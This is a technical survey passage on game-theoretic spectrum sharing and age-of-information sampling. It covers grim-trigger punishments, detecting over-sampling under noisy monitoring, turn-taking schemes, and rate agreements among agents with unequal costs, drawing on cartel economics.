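Gopal and colleagues apply a grim trigger to a channel shared by two networks. One connects vehicles that broadcast their position and speed, and is meant to keep the average age of this information low. The other is a WiFi network meant to achieve high throughput, the amount of data delivered. The example comes from the United States, where regulators let WiFi use a band once reserved for vehicles.

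In each slot, a device tosses a possibly biased coin to decide which network may transmit. A network that disobeys the device sets off the trigger. When each network has one node and collisions last as long as successful transmissions, a fair coin helps both networks. It lowers the vehicle's expected age after the slot from 2.02 to 1.515 and raises the WiFi network's expected throughput from zero to 0.505.

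As a network grows, its nodes also collide with one another, which the coin can't prevent. Gopal and colleagues simulated networks of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50 nodes, with discount factors and coin biases from 0.01 to 0.99. They averaged the results over 100,000 runs of 1,000 slots each. For every setting, they checked whether either network would gain by disobeying the coin.

The range of discount factors and coin biases that sustain cooperation shrinks as the networks grow. When collisions are at least as long as successes, it almost disappears at ten nodes in each network. Cooperation breaks down because the WiFi network loses slots it would get under competition. When the vehicles compete for the channel and their data are still fairly fresh, they often stay silent and leave whole slots to the WiFi network. Under the coin, the WiFi network can't use the vehicles' turns, even when the vehicles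 don't transmit. A rule that passed unused turns to the other network might reduce this loss.

With short collisions, cooperation also becomes harder to sustain as the networks grow, but now the vehicles prefer to compete. In one simulation with five nodes in each network, all five vehicles transmit in each of the first 36 slots, so they collide every time and deliver nothing. They do this because a collision keeps the slot short, and Gopal and colleagues also calculate payoffs once per slot. In real time, the vehicles' data age just as fast during a collision as at any other time, so this part of the result may have little bearing on a network where age in real time matters.

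Gopal and colleagues chose the grim trigger because they considered it the strongest possible threat. They argue that if it fails, milder punishments are unlikely to work. But the grim trigger's return to the selfish equilibrium isn't always the harshest credible punishment, as flooding showed on the displacement network. Here, the vehicles could cut WiFi's throughput to zero by transmitting in every slot. It remains open whether a threat of that kind, with a reward for carrying it out, could sustain cooperation between larger networks.

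### Turns that follow need

An agent needs its turn more at some times than at others. *Sharing of Unlicensed Spectrum by Strategic Operators* (Teng, Guo and Honig, 2014) describes a scheme in which mobile operators lend each other bandwidth. The operators divide a band equally, and at the start of each slot, which may last from a few seconds to several minutes, each reports whether its traffic is high or low. An operator with low traffic lends a fixed amount of bandwidth to one with high traffic. No money changes hands, but each loan is recorded, and no operator may borrow or lend beyond a set balance.

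The balance discourages lying. An operator that falsely reports high traffic gets extra bandwidth when it has little use for it, and uses up credit it may need later. One that falsely reports low traffic gives up bandwidth when it is most valuable. The other operators can't detect a false report, but they can see when an operator uses more of the band than it is entitled to. If one does, all operators use the whole band at full power for a fixed number of slots before they cooperate again. Teng and colleagues prove that reporting honestly and following the scheme is an equilibrium if the operators are patient enough and the loans and punishment are suitably sized.

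In a numerical example with two operators, a strong signal (30 decibels above the noise) and δ = 0.99, lending brings in 16 per cent more revenue than a fixed equal division of the band and 400 per cent more than uncoordinated use. Most of the gain comes from dividing the band, which by itself more than quadruples revenue. The figures are based on an assumed revenue formula, not on data from operators, but they suggest that a designer should first establish a simple division and add lending later.

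Singh, Koufos and colleagues propose a scheme without traffic reports in *Repeated Spectrum Sharing Games in Multi-Operator Heterogeneous Networks*. Two operators pool part of their spectrum for indoor transmitters, which can interfere with the other operator's outdoor ones. Either operator can ask the other to stop using some channels for a short time. It asks when its gain would be above one threshold, and grants a request when its loss would be below another. Each operator keeps count of these favours and sets its thresholds so that what it gives and takes should balance in the long run.

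In one simulation, most customers are inside buildings served by the other operator. Without favours, pooling lowers the data rate of the median customer served from outdoors by 46 per cent, compared with not sharing. With favours, the loss is 15 per cent. Singh and colleagues leave open whether their thresholds form an equilibrium of the repeated game, so an operator might still gain by asking for favours too often or granting too few.

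Agents can also lose turns as a punishment. *Can Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Protect Passive Radio Sciences?* (2026) considers suspending a violator's access for a number of intervals. This works only if others can reliably detect violations and identify the violator. On an unlicensed channel, a suspended agent can still transmit and jam everyone else, so suspension needs either an authority that can enforce it or a threat that the other agents will contend for the channel.

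### Whether agents find turns by themselves

Turn-taking can emerge without an agreement. Catania and colleagues study two sensors, each with a limited stock of transmissions. Each sensor transmits once the age of their shared data passes a threshold, which rises as that sensor's stock runs down. In one simulation, sensor 1 starts with 8 transmissions and sensor 2 with 16. The threshold formula gives about 124 for sensor 1 and 112 for sensor 2, so sensor 2 goes first. It sends eight updates alone, then the two share the work, with only one collision. For a large range of settings, the average age is less than 10 per cent above the lowest achievable. But these sensors benefit from each other's updates, whereas rival traffic services do not.

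Competing agents may do much worse. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had between two and ten Q-learning programs compete repeatedly for a single prize. A program that claimed the prize alone got all of it. If several claimed it, each got a small share, and if all did, nobody got anything. Rewards often scored above 0.9 out of 1 for fairness, but the programs took turns less well than programs that acted at random. On one measure, programs without a memory of earlier episodes fell 20 per cent short of random play with two players and 92 per cent short with ten. With memory, the shortfall was 76 per cent with five players and 10 per cent with ten.

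Giving agents equal numbers of turns is a poor guide to how fresh their information will be, because the order of turns matters so much. If A sends in 50 slots of length 1 and B sends in the next 50, repeatedly, each gets half the channel, but the average age of each agent's information at the end of a slot is 13.75. If they alternated every slot, the average would be 1.5. A designer should therefore measure the gaps between an agent's turns as well as its share of the turns.

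A shared signal can help agents learn whose turn it is, even if the signal means nothing. In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014), agents observe a common random value and learn who should use the channel for each value. Their method reaches an efficient allocation in polynomial time, so the time required doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Cigler and Faltings also report that another team implemented the algorithm on a real wireless network, where devices can use the data already being transmitted as the signal and so may not need a separate device to generate it.

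## Detecting over-sampling when measurements are noisy

Each punishment described so far begins when an agent notices a breach. In Hao and Duan's scheme, agents infer the others' total rate from their own average age. This inference is exact only if a round is long enough for the average to settle. In shorter rounds, measurements contain errors, so agents sometimes miss a cheat and sometimes punish when nobody has cheated.

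### Working out the others' rate

The calculation uses the age formula backwards. Agent i knows its own rate λᵢ, the capacity μ and its average age, so it can solve for the total rate of the others:

λ₋ᵢ = μ × λᵢ × (average age) − λᵢ − μ

In the running example, where μ = 1, an agent sampling at the agreed rate of 1 can calculate its rival's rate by subtracting 2 from the average age. An average age of 3 means the rival is also sampling at 1, while an average age of 3.41 means it is sampling at 1.41, the most profitable rate for a cheat.

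Only a high reading needs to raise an alarm, because an agent that drops from 1 to 0.9 raises its own cost from 4 to 4.12.

Suppose the unit of time is a minute, so that each traffic service sends one report a minute and the network takes a minute on average to deliver one. Service B wants a test that raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest rounds and catches 90 per cent of cheats at 1.41. If B uses only its average age, it needs about 38 hours of data, because a few long gaps between deliveries have a large effect on the average.

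B can halve that time by counting how many of its own reports get through. Each report has a 33 per cent chance of getting through if both services sample at 1, and a 29 per cent chance if A cheats by sampling at 1.41. Whether one report gets through doesn't affect the next, so a standard sample-size formula applies. It gives about 1,130 reports, or 19 hours. Testing for drops in A's rate as well would take about 1,390 reports.

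Larger groups need more data to detect cheating. With ten agents, a lone cheat does best at a rate of 3.16, and the others need about 2,960 reports each to detect the cheating with the same error rates.

(These figures, and the others below where no paper is named, are arithmetic from the model with the usual normal approximation. Recompute them before use.)

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

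Economists encountered this problem when studying cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to restrict output but see only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak. The firms cooperate as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When it falls below that level, they compete for several periods, then cooperate again.

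In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so every price war follows a random drop in demand. The firms must fight these wars anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each could profit by cheating.

Sampling agents are in the same position. Suppose they use the grim trigger, with 5 per cent false alarms and 90 per cent detection. Cheating now raises the chance of punishment by 85 percentage points instead of making it certain. The cheat also has less to lose, because a false alarm would eventually have ended the cooperation anyway. It keeps to the agreement if

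0.172 ≤ δ × 0.85 × 0.236/(1 − 0.95δ)

The left side is the gain from cheating. The fraction on the right is the value of continued cooperation, which survives each honest round with probability 0.95. The patience threshold rises from 0.42 to 0.47.

That is a small change, but false alarms do more harm to agents that would never have cheated. At δ = 0.9, cooperation without false alarms saves each agent a discounted total of 2.36 compared with selfish sampling. With false alarms, it saves 1.63, so the agents lose 31 per cent of the benefit. (A punishment that ends after two rounds cuts this loss to 8 per cent and still deters a cheat at 1.41.)

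The 5 per cent false-alarm rate has to apply to all the services' tests combined. If both services run their own 5 per cent test and either can start the punishment, false alarms are nearly twice as frequent.

### How long a round should be

Shorter rounds make agents effectively more patient, but they also leave less data for each test.

Suppose each service has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the network in any hour and doesn't otherwise discount the future, so δ is 0.99 per hour. This might describe services set up for a festival. δ per round then falls to the threshold of 0.42 when a round lasts about 86 hours. With longer rounds, even perfect measurement would not deter cheating. Established firms are far more patient and could use much longer rounds.

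The table uses the test that counts delivered reports, with 5 per cent false alarms per round and a grim trigger.

| Length of a round | δ per round | Chance of catching a cheat at 1.41 | δ needed to deter that cheat | Benefit lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 hours** | 0.98 | 23% | 0.83 | 71% |
| **10 hours** | 0.90 | 68% | 0.55 | 32% |
| **19 hours** | 0.83 | 90% | 0.47 | 19% |
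| **40 hours** | 0.67 | over 99% | 0.44 | 9% |
| **80 hours** | 0.45 | over 99% | 0.44 | 4% |
| **100 hours** | 0.37 | over 99% | 0.44 | agreement fails |

Two-hour rounds deter the cheat but lose most of the benefit of cooperation, because a false alarm ends it after 40 hours on average. By this measure, longer rounds look better up to the length at which they suddenly fail. This conclusion will change when breaches are smaller.

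Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguish three changes that have the same effect when players observe one another perfectly: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which actions stay fixed, and a shorter delay before players receive the accumulated information. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but shortening either the period or the delay makes cooperation harder when the rate is already low. A planner may therefore do better to collect data continuously and release it in batches.

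A more general limit comes from Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*. They prove that in any equilibrium

gain from cheating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the agent's payoff)

Detectability measures how much cheating changes the probabilities of the signals others might see. It is zero if cheating doesn't change those probabilities. All three quantities are averages over the whole game, with later rounds discounted.

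In the running example with one-hour rounds, sixty reports give a detectability of about 0.55 for a cheat at 1.41, and δ/(1 − δ) is 99. To deter a gain of 0.172, an agent's cost must then vary from round to round with a standard deviation of at least about 0.023. Costs therefore have to respond to signals, and because the signals are partly luck, honest agents will sometimes have higher costs.

The formula also limits what a designer can achieve by changing the length of rounds, because halving a short round roughly halves both the detectability and 1 − δ, so their ratio hardly changes. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when this ratio is very small, players can do little better than in one-round play. When it is large, they can sustain almost any outcome that improves on the one-round equilibria, provided that everyone sees the same signals, each player's action produces its own separate signal,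 and no signal is too rare. The second result doesn't directly apply to a network with three or more agents, because an agent's own age reveals only the total rate of the others.

They illustrate the limit with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1 and mutual defection gives 0. Each player's action produces a signal that is correct with some probability. At δ = 0.9, their formula caps the average payoff at 0.997 if signals are correct 90 per cent of the time, at 0.87 for 60 per cent, and at 0.5 for 55 per cent.

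### Small breaches

An agent can cheat at a rate below 1.41, sampling only slightly above the agreed rate and hoping that the others mistake the increase for noise. The next table shows what A gains and loses against B's 19-hour test under the grim trigger.

| A's rate | Gain this round | Chance of an alarm | Expected later loss at δ = 0.8 | Expected later loss at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
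| **1.01** | 0.010 | 5.9% | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| **1.05** | 0.045 | 10.4% | 0.042 | 0.079 |
| **1.10** | 0.082 | 18.8% | 0.109 | 0.202 |
| **1.41** | 0.172 | 90% | 0.67 | 1.25 |

At δ = 0.8, the threat deters large breaches but not small ones. When A raises its rate slightly, its gain is almost equal to the increase in its rate, so the expected punishment has to grow at least as fast. Deterring small breaches therefore depends on how steeply the probability of an alarm rises just above the agreed rate, which is hard to infer from the 90 per cent chance of catching a large cheat. To deter even the smallest breach with this test, δ must be at least 0.88, compared with 0.47 to deter cheating at a rate of 1.41.

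A stricter test makes this problem worse. If B reduces false alarms from 5 to 1 per cent, the alarm probability rises only about a quarter as steeply, and the required δ increases to 0.96. Short punishments don't deter small breaches either, although two rounds at the selfish rate deter a cheat at 1.41 when δ is 0.9.

The bound from Sugaya and Wolitzky gives the same ranking. Halving a small breach halves its gain but cuts its detectability to a quarter. With one-hour rounds, deterring small breaches requires an agent's cost to have a standard deviation of about 0.055, more than twice what is needed to deter the cheat at 1.41. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that for small changes in a continuous action, detectability becomes *Fisher information*, a standard measure of how precisely data can reveal an unknown quantity.

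As with impatient agents, the designer can raise the agreed rate to weaken the temptation to exceed it. At δ = 0.99 per hour, rounds of 10 hours can sustain an agreed rate of about 1.06, which avoids about 67 per cent of the cost of selfish sampling after the losses from false alarms. Rounds of 19 hours can sustain about 1.17 and avoid about 72 per cent, while rounds of 40 hours can sustain only about 1.5 and avoid about 27 per cent. The 40-hour round is therefore a poor choice, although it looked attractive when the only possible breach was a large one.

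### A distress signal that moves turns around

Under the grim trigger, a false alarm makes everyone worse off. A scheme that takes something from one agent and gives it to another can avoid most of this waste. *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Among Repeatedly Interacting Selfish Users With Imperfect Monitoring* proposes such a scheme for radio users who interfere so strongly that they do best to transmit one at a time.

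A server measures the total interference, with some error, and broadcasts a one-bit distress signal if the reading exceeds a limit. The signal doesn't identify anyone. Every user keeps a running score of how urgently each user is owed a turn, and the user with the highest score transmits next.

If a turn passes without a distress signal, the user that has just transmitted usually loses priority for the next turn and the waiting users gain priority. If there is a signal, the waiting users lose priority, because one of them may have transmitted out of turn, and the user whose turn it was keeps a high priority for the next one. All the users continue to take turns after a false alarm, so no transmission time is wasted.

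The scheme works only if transmitting out of turn makes a distress signal more likely. The user whose turn it is must also have no reason to change its power, which is true if more power always helps it. Each user needs a minimum share of the turns, so that it has something to lose, and δ must be above a threshold for which the paper gives a formula.

For example, suppose a distress signal occurs 5 per cent of the time when only one of two users transmits and 90 per cent of the time when both do. If a user that transmits out of turn gets a fifth of what it would get alone, the formulas require each user to have at least 22 per cent of the turns and δ to be at least 0.65. If it gets half, no division of the turns works.

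One bit is much less information than general theory requires. The paper cites a folk theorem by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin under which the number of distinguishable signals has to grow with the number of power levels. Two users with ten levels each would need at least 19 different signals.

In simulations, the scheme delivered more data than the best constant power levels once interference between users was about as strong as each user's own signal. With five users and interference at least twice that strong, no constant power levels could guarantee every user a tenth of its maximum. The scheme failed when interference was very weak, because a user could transmit out of turn and still get a clear signal through.

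The paper also compares the turn-taking scheme with punishments in which everyone transmits at full power for a fixed time, using the best punishment length for each setting. Turn-taking did better at every error level tested, with false-alarm limits of 10, 30 and 50 per cent. However, it requires patience, with δ above roughly 0.92 to 0.95 in the simulations that varied the measurement error and the false-alarm limit.

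Before play starts, the server needs to know each user's highest achievable payoff, which the users report themselves. The equilibrium result covers only what users do after reporting, so a designer would still have to consider whether they might lie in their reports.

### A test that limits false alarms for the whole game

A test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each round will almost certainly raise one eventually. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) develops a test whose total chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit even if the game never ends.

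The players agree to randomise their actions with certain probabilities, but they see only the actions themselves. For instance, two agents on a channel where overlapping transmissions collide might agree that each will transmit in each slot with probability one half. If one agent then transmits in five consecutive slots, it may be cheating or following the agreement.

Each player keeps a score for every opponent, starting at 1. After each round, the player estimates the probability of the opponent's latest action from that opponent's past behaviour, divides it by the agreed probability of that action, and multiplies the score by the result. If the opponent is honest, the score does not grow on average. If the opponent keeps cheating in the same way, its past behaviour predicts its actions better than the agreement does, and the score rises exponentially.

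Permanent punishment begins when any score reaches the number of players divided by the chosen false-alarm limit. With two players and a limit of 5 per cent, the cut-off is 40. Ville's inequality, a theorem on such scores, guarantees that the chance of ever punishing honest players is at most 5 per cent. Larger groups need a higher cut-off because they run more tests.

This guarantee makes detection slower. If the agreed probability is 0.5, the score of a cheat that transmits with probability 0.75 reaches 40 after roughly 40 slots, but a cheat that uses 0.55 takes about 1,400 slots to reach the same score. Capitaine and colleagues show that the patience condition applies to δ raised to the power of the expected detection time. A loss that begins 40 rounds from now counts for at least half its size only if δ is at least 0.983.

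A serious weakness of the test is that it is guaranteed to detect only cheating that uses the same probabilities in every round. An agent could behave well for a long time and then cheat while its old data hide the change. The strategy is therefore a Nash equilibrium against constant cheating, but the proof does not establish that it is subgame-perfect.

Their alternative divides the game into batches of equal length and tests each one separately, so an agent can't use good behaviour in earlier batches to hide a new breach. The result covers every kind of deviation, and the strategy is approximately subgame-perfect, except after some unlikely histories. But the false-alarm guarantee now applies to each batch, so the risk of a false alarm grows over the game. An agent can also take its most profitable actions early in a batch and compensate later, and longer batches give it more room to do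 so.

Neither version fits the sampling game directly, because in both, all the players see what each player did. Sampling agents have their own noisy data, which usually don't show who sent what. A provider that can observe each agent's traffic could run the tests and publish the results. Publishing them would also tell every agent at the same time whether a punishment had begun.

### When agents see different evidence

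Suppose noise in B's reports happens to set off B's test for cheating, and A doesn't know about the alarm. If both agents are following the agreement, B can infer that A hasn't cheated and that the alarm is false. If A's data are independent of B's, B also learns nothing from the alarm about what A has seen. B therefore expects A to keep cooperating, and over-sampling is no more attractive to B than before the alarm. If B preferred to cooperate then, it still does and won't carry out the punishment, but A can cheat freely if B never punishes.

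This is the main difficulty of *private monitoring*, where each player sees its own signal, and it helps explain the negative result Cavounidis and colleagues found for such signals.

Players can get around the problem by sending public messages. In *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2024), every player sends a message after seeing its private signal, and the others then act on the messages. The paper identifies conditions for a folk theorem in which every player would lose at least a fixed amount by breaking the agreement or by sending a false message that affects future play. The combined messages must reveal that someone deviated and help to distinguish one player's deviations from another's. Hao and Duan's planner could collect such messages, but it would need a rule that makes honest reporting worthwhile.

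Radio devices may also be out of range of one another. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studies players who see only their neighbours' actions and can send messages only to their neighbours. If they are patient enough, they can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its minmax payoff, whatever the payoffs of the game, if and only if the network stays connected after the removal of any one player. (The result needs a technical condition on the range of possible payoffs.)

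If three devices, A, B and C, are connected in a line and A cheats, only B sees it, so C has to rely on B's report. B could keep quiet or accuse A falsely. If A and C were also neighbours, C would see A's action directly. In a larger ring, reports of a breach can travel in both directions, so no single device can block them.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's scheme, the players punish the cheat and then reward the punishers. Benso's strategy adds a step before the punishment, in which the players spread the cheat's name through the network. Every message includes a fresh random number. A player that catches a neighbour lying passes on the number from the false message as evidence.

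Spreading the name can take a long time. The protocol's length depends on the longest loop in the network, and for a ring of ten players it runs for 119 rounds. δ must be about 0.994 for a loss that starts 119 rounds later to count for half its size. Benso also assumes that players see their neighbours' actions without error, so the protocol doesn't deal with false alarms caused by noise.

In large groups, signals can carry too little information per player to sustain cooperation. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) considers groups in which each player's actions are observed with independent noise. It shows that cooperation is impossible if the information the signals can carry, divided by the number of players, is much smaller than the discount rate. A network that gains users therefore needs better monitoring or more patient users.

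### Rule-breaking by real devices

Some devices that share a channel already break the rules about when to transmit. Wi-Fi cards, for example, are supposed to wait a random time before transmitting so that they don't all start at once. Bianchi and colleagues measured this behaviour in commercial cards in 2007 and found some that departed from the standard.

A card that waits too briefly gains an advantage over its neighbours, much like an agent that over-samples. But its owner may not know this, and the threat of punishment will not change how the card behaves. Under a grim trigger, one such card could end cooperation for the whole network. A designer should therefore measure each device on its own before the agreement starts, and give the owner of a faulty one the chance to repair or replace it before punishment begins.

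Capitaine and colleagues point to two systems outside networking that already use statistical evidence to enforce rules. Financial auditors compare a firm's accounts with predictions from trends or statistical models and investigate discrepancies. In professional sport, the Athlete Biological Passport tracks an athlete's blood and other markers over time, and sanctions follow when natural variation is a sufficiently unlikely explanation for the changes. Both systems can sanction an individual firm or athlete, so a false alarm doesn't end cooperation for everyone else.

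## Setting rates for agents with unequal costs

When agents have unequal sampling costs, the one with the lowest cost is the hardest to hold to its agreed rate. We assume for now that all agents know each other's costs.

### Why the cheapest agent is the hardest to hold

Hao and Duan give an example with two agents on a network with μ = 1. Agent A's updates cost 1 each and agent B's cost 1.5. They report patience thresholds of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and direct calculation from their formula gives 0.68 and 0.26.

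| | Agent A (c = 1) | Agent B (c = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish rate** | 1.51 | 1.29 |
| **Jointly optimal rate** | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| **Cost at the selfish equilibrium** | 4.03 | 4.88 |
| **Cost at the joint optimum** | 3.94 | 4.53 |
| **Gain from cheating once** | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| **Loss in each later round** | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| **Patience threshold** | 0.68 | 0.26 |

(As before, worked figures need recomputing before use.)

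A gains more than B by cheating and loses less when the selfish equilibrium returns. The joint optimum takes into account the harm each update does to the other agent, about 1.15 for an update by A and 1.07 for one by B. Including this harm more than doubles A's cost per update but raises B's by only 72 per cent. A therefore has to cut its rate by more than B does, and gets a smaller cut from B in return.

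The gap widens as A's updates get cheaper. Here B's cost stays at 1.5:

| A's cost per update | A's threshold | B's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 3.38 | 0.03 |

The last two rows are a serious problem, because no discount factor can exceed 1.

### Three ranges of patience

Hao and Duan assume that all agents share one discount factor, δ, and compare it with each agent's threshold. If δ is at or above the highest threshold, every agent samples at its jointly optimal rate. If δ is between the lowest and highest thresholds, the agents with higher costs still sample at their jointly optimal rates, while those with lower costs get rates above theirs. If δ is below the lowest threshold, every agent gets a rate above its joint optimum.

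The earlier formula for relaxed rates still applies, but each agent now has its own version:

λᵢ = mᵢ − √(mᵢ² − bᵢ²)

Here bᵢ = √((1 + λ₋ᵢ/μ)/cᵢ) is agent i's best reply to the others' agreed rates, and mᵢ is δ times its selfish rate plus (1 − δ) times bᵢ. Since bᵢ depends on the others' rates, the designer has to solve the equations for all the relaxed agents together. (In two of their proofs, Hao and Duan print the quadratic behind this formula with a misplaced cost and a stray square root. The formulas in their propositions are correct.)

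For costs of 1 and 1.5, the results are:

| δ | A's rate | B's rate | A's cost | B's cost | Share of the avoidable loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.51 | 1.29 | 4.03 | 4.88 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 3.95 | 4.77 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 1.11 | 0.94 | 3.86 | 4.65 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3.88 | 4.59 | 99% |
| 0.69 or more | 0.93 | 0.87 | 3.94 | 4.53 | 100% |

The row for δ = 0.3 does not follow Hao and Duan's rule, which starts the middle range at B's threshold of 0.26. That threshold assumes A samples at 0.93, but A samples faster in the middle range, so B gains more by cheating and loses less afterwards. At δ = 0.3, their rule would raise A's rate to 1.06 and leave B's at 0.87, but B would comply only if δ were at least 0.44. B can stay at its jointly optimal rate only when δ is about 0.38 or higher. A designer should therefore recheck every agent's threshold after raising any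 agent's rate.

A's cost is lowest in the row for δ = 0.3 and rises after that. As A becomes more patient, the designer can ask it for more restraint, and most of the benefit goes to B. This gives A a reason to seem less patient than it is.

### When the joint optimum harms one agent

When each update costs A 0.1 and B 1.5, the joint optimum lowers the total cost from 9.39 to 7.46. B's cost falls from 7.27 to 4.85, but A's rises from 2.11 to 2.61 because A has to cut its rate from 5.56 to 1.38 and gains too little from B's restraint to make up for it. A is better off at the selfish equilibrium, which is why its threshold is 3.38 and the threat of returning to that equilibrium can't deter it, however patient it is.

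With B's cost at 1.5, this begins when A's cost falls below about 0.69, a little under half of B's. A gap this large seems quite possible between a traffic service with many volunteers and one that pays for every report.

Hao and Duan never check whether a threshold exceeds 1. Their rules still give usable rates when one does, because δ then always falls in the middle or lower range. But their claim that the mechanism approaches the joint optimum as δ increases is false in this case. Pairs like this one produce the infinite price of anarchy, so the threat is weakest where selfish sampling does the most damage.

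### Letting the cheap agent sample more

The simplest remedy is to ask less of A, which Hao and Duan's equation does automatically. As δ nears 1, A's rate is about 2.31 and B's stays at 1.03. The total cost is then about 7.86, which removes 79 per cent of the avoidable loss. Less patient agents remove less of the loss. At δ = 0.5, A's rate is 2.80 and the total cost is 8.23.

Keeping B at its jointly optimal rate is not quite the best choice once A samples faster. The error is negligible in this example, about 0.001, but it grows as the agents' costs become more unequal. If A's updates cost 0.0001 and B's cost 1, the total cost is 45.9 under selfish sampling and 6.7 at the joint optimum. As δ nears 1, Hao and Duan's rule lowers the total to 23.0. Letting B sample at about 3.2 instead of 1.3, and A at about 46, lowers it to 20.0. The threat of returning to the selfish equilibrium can therefore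 more than halve the total cost in an extreme case, but the agents remain far from the joint optimum.

Separate rates also require the agents to accept and remember different numbers. Cartels have had the same difficulty with prices. *Heterogeneous firms can always collude on a minimum price* (Harrington, 2016) points out that there may be no single price at which every member of a cartel of unequal firms earns more than it would by competing. It cites a study of medical providers who tried to coordinate their charge for flu vaccinations, which found that any common price would have left some of them worse off. Sampling agents can face the same obstacle. With costs of 0.1 and 1.5, any common rate leaves A with a cost of at least 2.63, well above the 2.11 it incurs under selfish play.

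Harrington proves that a common *minimum* price can always help every firm if the firms are patient enough. A minimum slightly above the lowest competitive price binds only the cheapest seller. That firm loses very little by charging slightly more than its best price, and it gains more than it loses when its rivals raise their prices in response. The providers' association recommended a minimum of $38.

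The equivalent for sampling is a cap that binds only the fastest sampler, and Harrington's argument still applies because an agent's best rate falls when its rival's does. If the agents cap rates at 4.6, A slows down from 5.56 to the cap, and B, still acting selfishly, slows down from 2.09 to 1.93. A saves 0.015 per round and B saves 0.48. A keeps to this cap if δ is at least 0.50, and nobody has to check B's rate. The total cost is still 8.89, though. A cap of 4 would lower it to 8.58 but would need a δ of at least 0.89, because A's saving almost disappears.

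### Punishing the cheap agent harder

The other remedy is for B to threaten a punishment severe enough to deter A. To raise A's cost above 2.61 even when A responds as well as it can, B would have to sample at a rate above 5.5, compared with 2.09 in the selfish equilibrium. At 5.5, B's own cost would be 10.9 per round.

If the agents are patient, the threat of one short flood can be enough to deter defection. At δ = 0.9, B could keep A at the joint optimum by threatening to sample at 13.4 for one round. That round would cost B 22. B could save 12 by not following through, but if that permanently restored the selfish equilibrium, B would lose a discounted 22 later, so it would carry out the threat.

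However, this agreement would be hard to recommend. B loses about 17 from a false alarm. After a real breach, both agents would prefer to cancel the flood. A also does better with no agreement than under this one, so it has good reason not to join.

Firms that compete on price can punish a low-cost rival far more cheaply. *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* (Miklós-Thal, 2008) examines a market where all customers go to the cheapest seller. After the low-cost firm cheats, its rival offers a price equal to the low-cost firm's unit cost. The low-cost firm has to match that price, so it serves everyone and earns nothing. The rival sells nothing and so loses nothing. With this punishment, two unequal firms can sustain some collusion at δ = 0.5, just as two equal firms can. The rival would lose money if any customers accepted its offer, and Miklós-Thal concedes that some readers may dislike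 this feature. B cannot punish without loss in this way, because every update it sends has a cost.

Even with the free threat, firms with unequal costs must be more patient than firms with equal costs to sustain an agreement that leaves no joint gains unused. Such an agreement sets a price above the low-cost firm's monopoly price, so that firm can cheat by charging the price it prefers and take its rival's customers too.

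Markets where firms choose quantities resemble sampling more closely. In *Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers*, Vasconcelos (2005) models firms that own unequal shares of an asset affecting their costs and can use stick-and-carrot punishments. A merger that makes the shares more unequal still hinders collusion. But in *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures*, Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos (2012) find that a medium degree of inequality helps collusion most when one firm has to bear a fixed cost of organising the cartel. The leader is then large enough to cover that cost, while the small firms still have reason to stay. A large traffic service might agree to run the monitoring for the same reason.

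Many cartels solve the problem with side payments. Miklós-Thal mentions Florida dairies that paid one another not to bid for school milk contracts, and shows that unequal costs generally make collusion easier when such payments are possible. In the example with costs of 0.1 and 1.5, B saves 2.42 per round at the joint optimum and A loses 0.50, so B could compensate A several times over. Without payments, the party with higher costs tends to have the advantage. Hattori finds in *Profit-Sharing vs Price-Fixing Collusion with Heterogeneous Firms* that a low-cost firm is more likely to stick to collusion with side payments, and a high-cost firm to collusion without them.

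### What each choice of rates treats as fair

Agents with unequal costs rarely agree on which rates are best, and any recommendation favours some agents over others. The table compares four rules for two agents with costs of 0.1 and 1.5. The last column gives the δ that both agents need under the grim trigger.

| Rule | A's rate | B's rate | A's cost | B's cost | Total | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
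| **No agreement** | 5.56 | 2.09 | 2.11 | 7.27 | 9.39 | any |
| **Lowest total** | 1.38 | 1.03 | 2.61 | 4.85 | 7.46 | none is enough |
| **Hao and Duan's relaxed rates, δ near 1** | 2.31 | 1.03 | 2.11 | 5.75 | 7.86 | close to 1 |
| **Nash bargaining** | 2.84 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 6.38 | 8.36 | 0.41 |
| **Equal savings** | 3.11 | 0.86 | 1.91 | 7.07 | 8.98 | 0.84 |

Minimizing the total cost counts each agent's costs equally, so it can leave A worse off if B gains more than A loses. Hao and Duan's rule gives A just enough of the benefit to keep it from cheating. When the agents are very patient, A needs no share to keep cooperating, so it saves nothing and B gets the whole benefit.

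*Nash bargaining* maximises the product of the two agents' savings relative to the selfish equilibrium. It is a standard prediction of what two parties would agree to if each could walk away. Friedman's *balanced temptation*, another rule from the cartel literature that Miklós-Thal reviews, gives every agent the same patience threshold. The Nash rates nearly satisfy this rule too, with thresholds of 0.41 for A and 0.39 for B, so they are a sensible compromise when the designer doubts the agents' patience.

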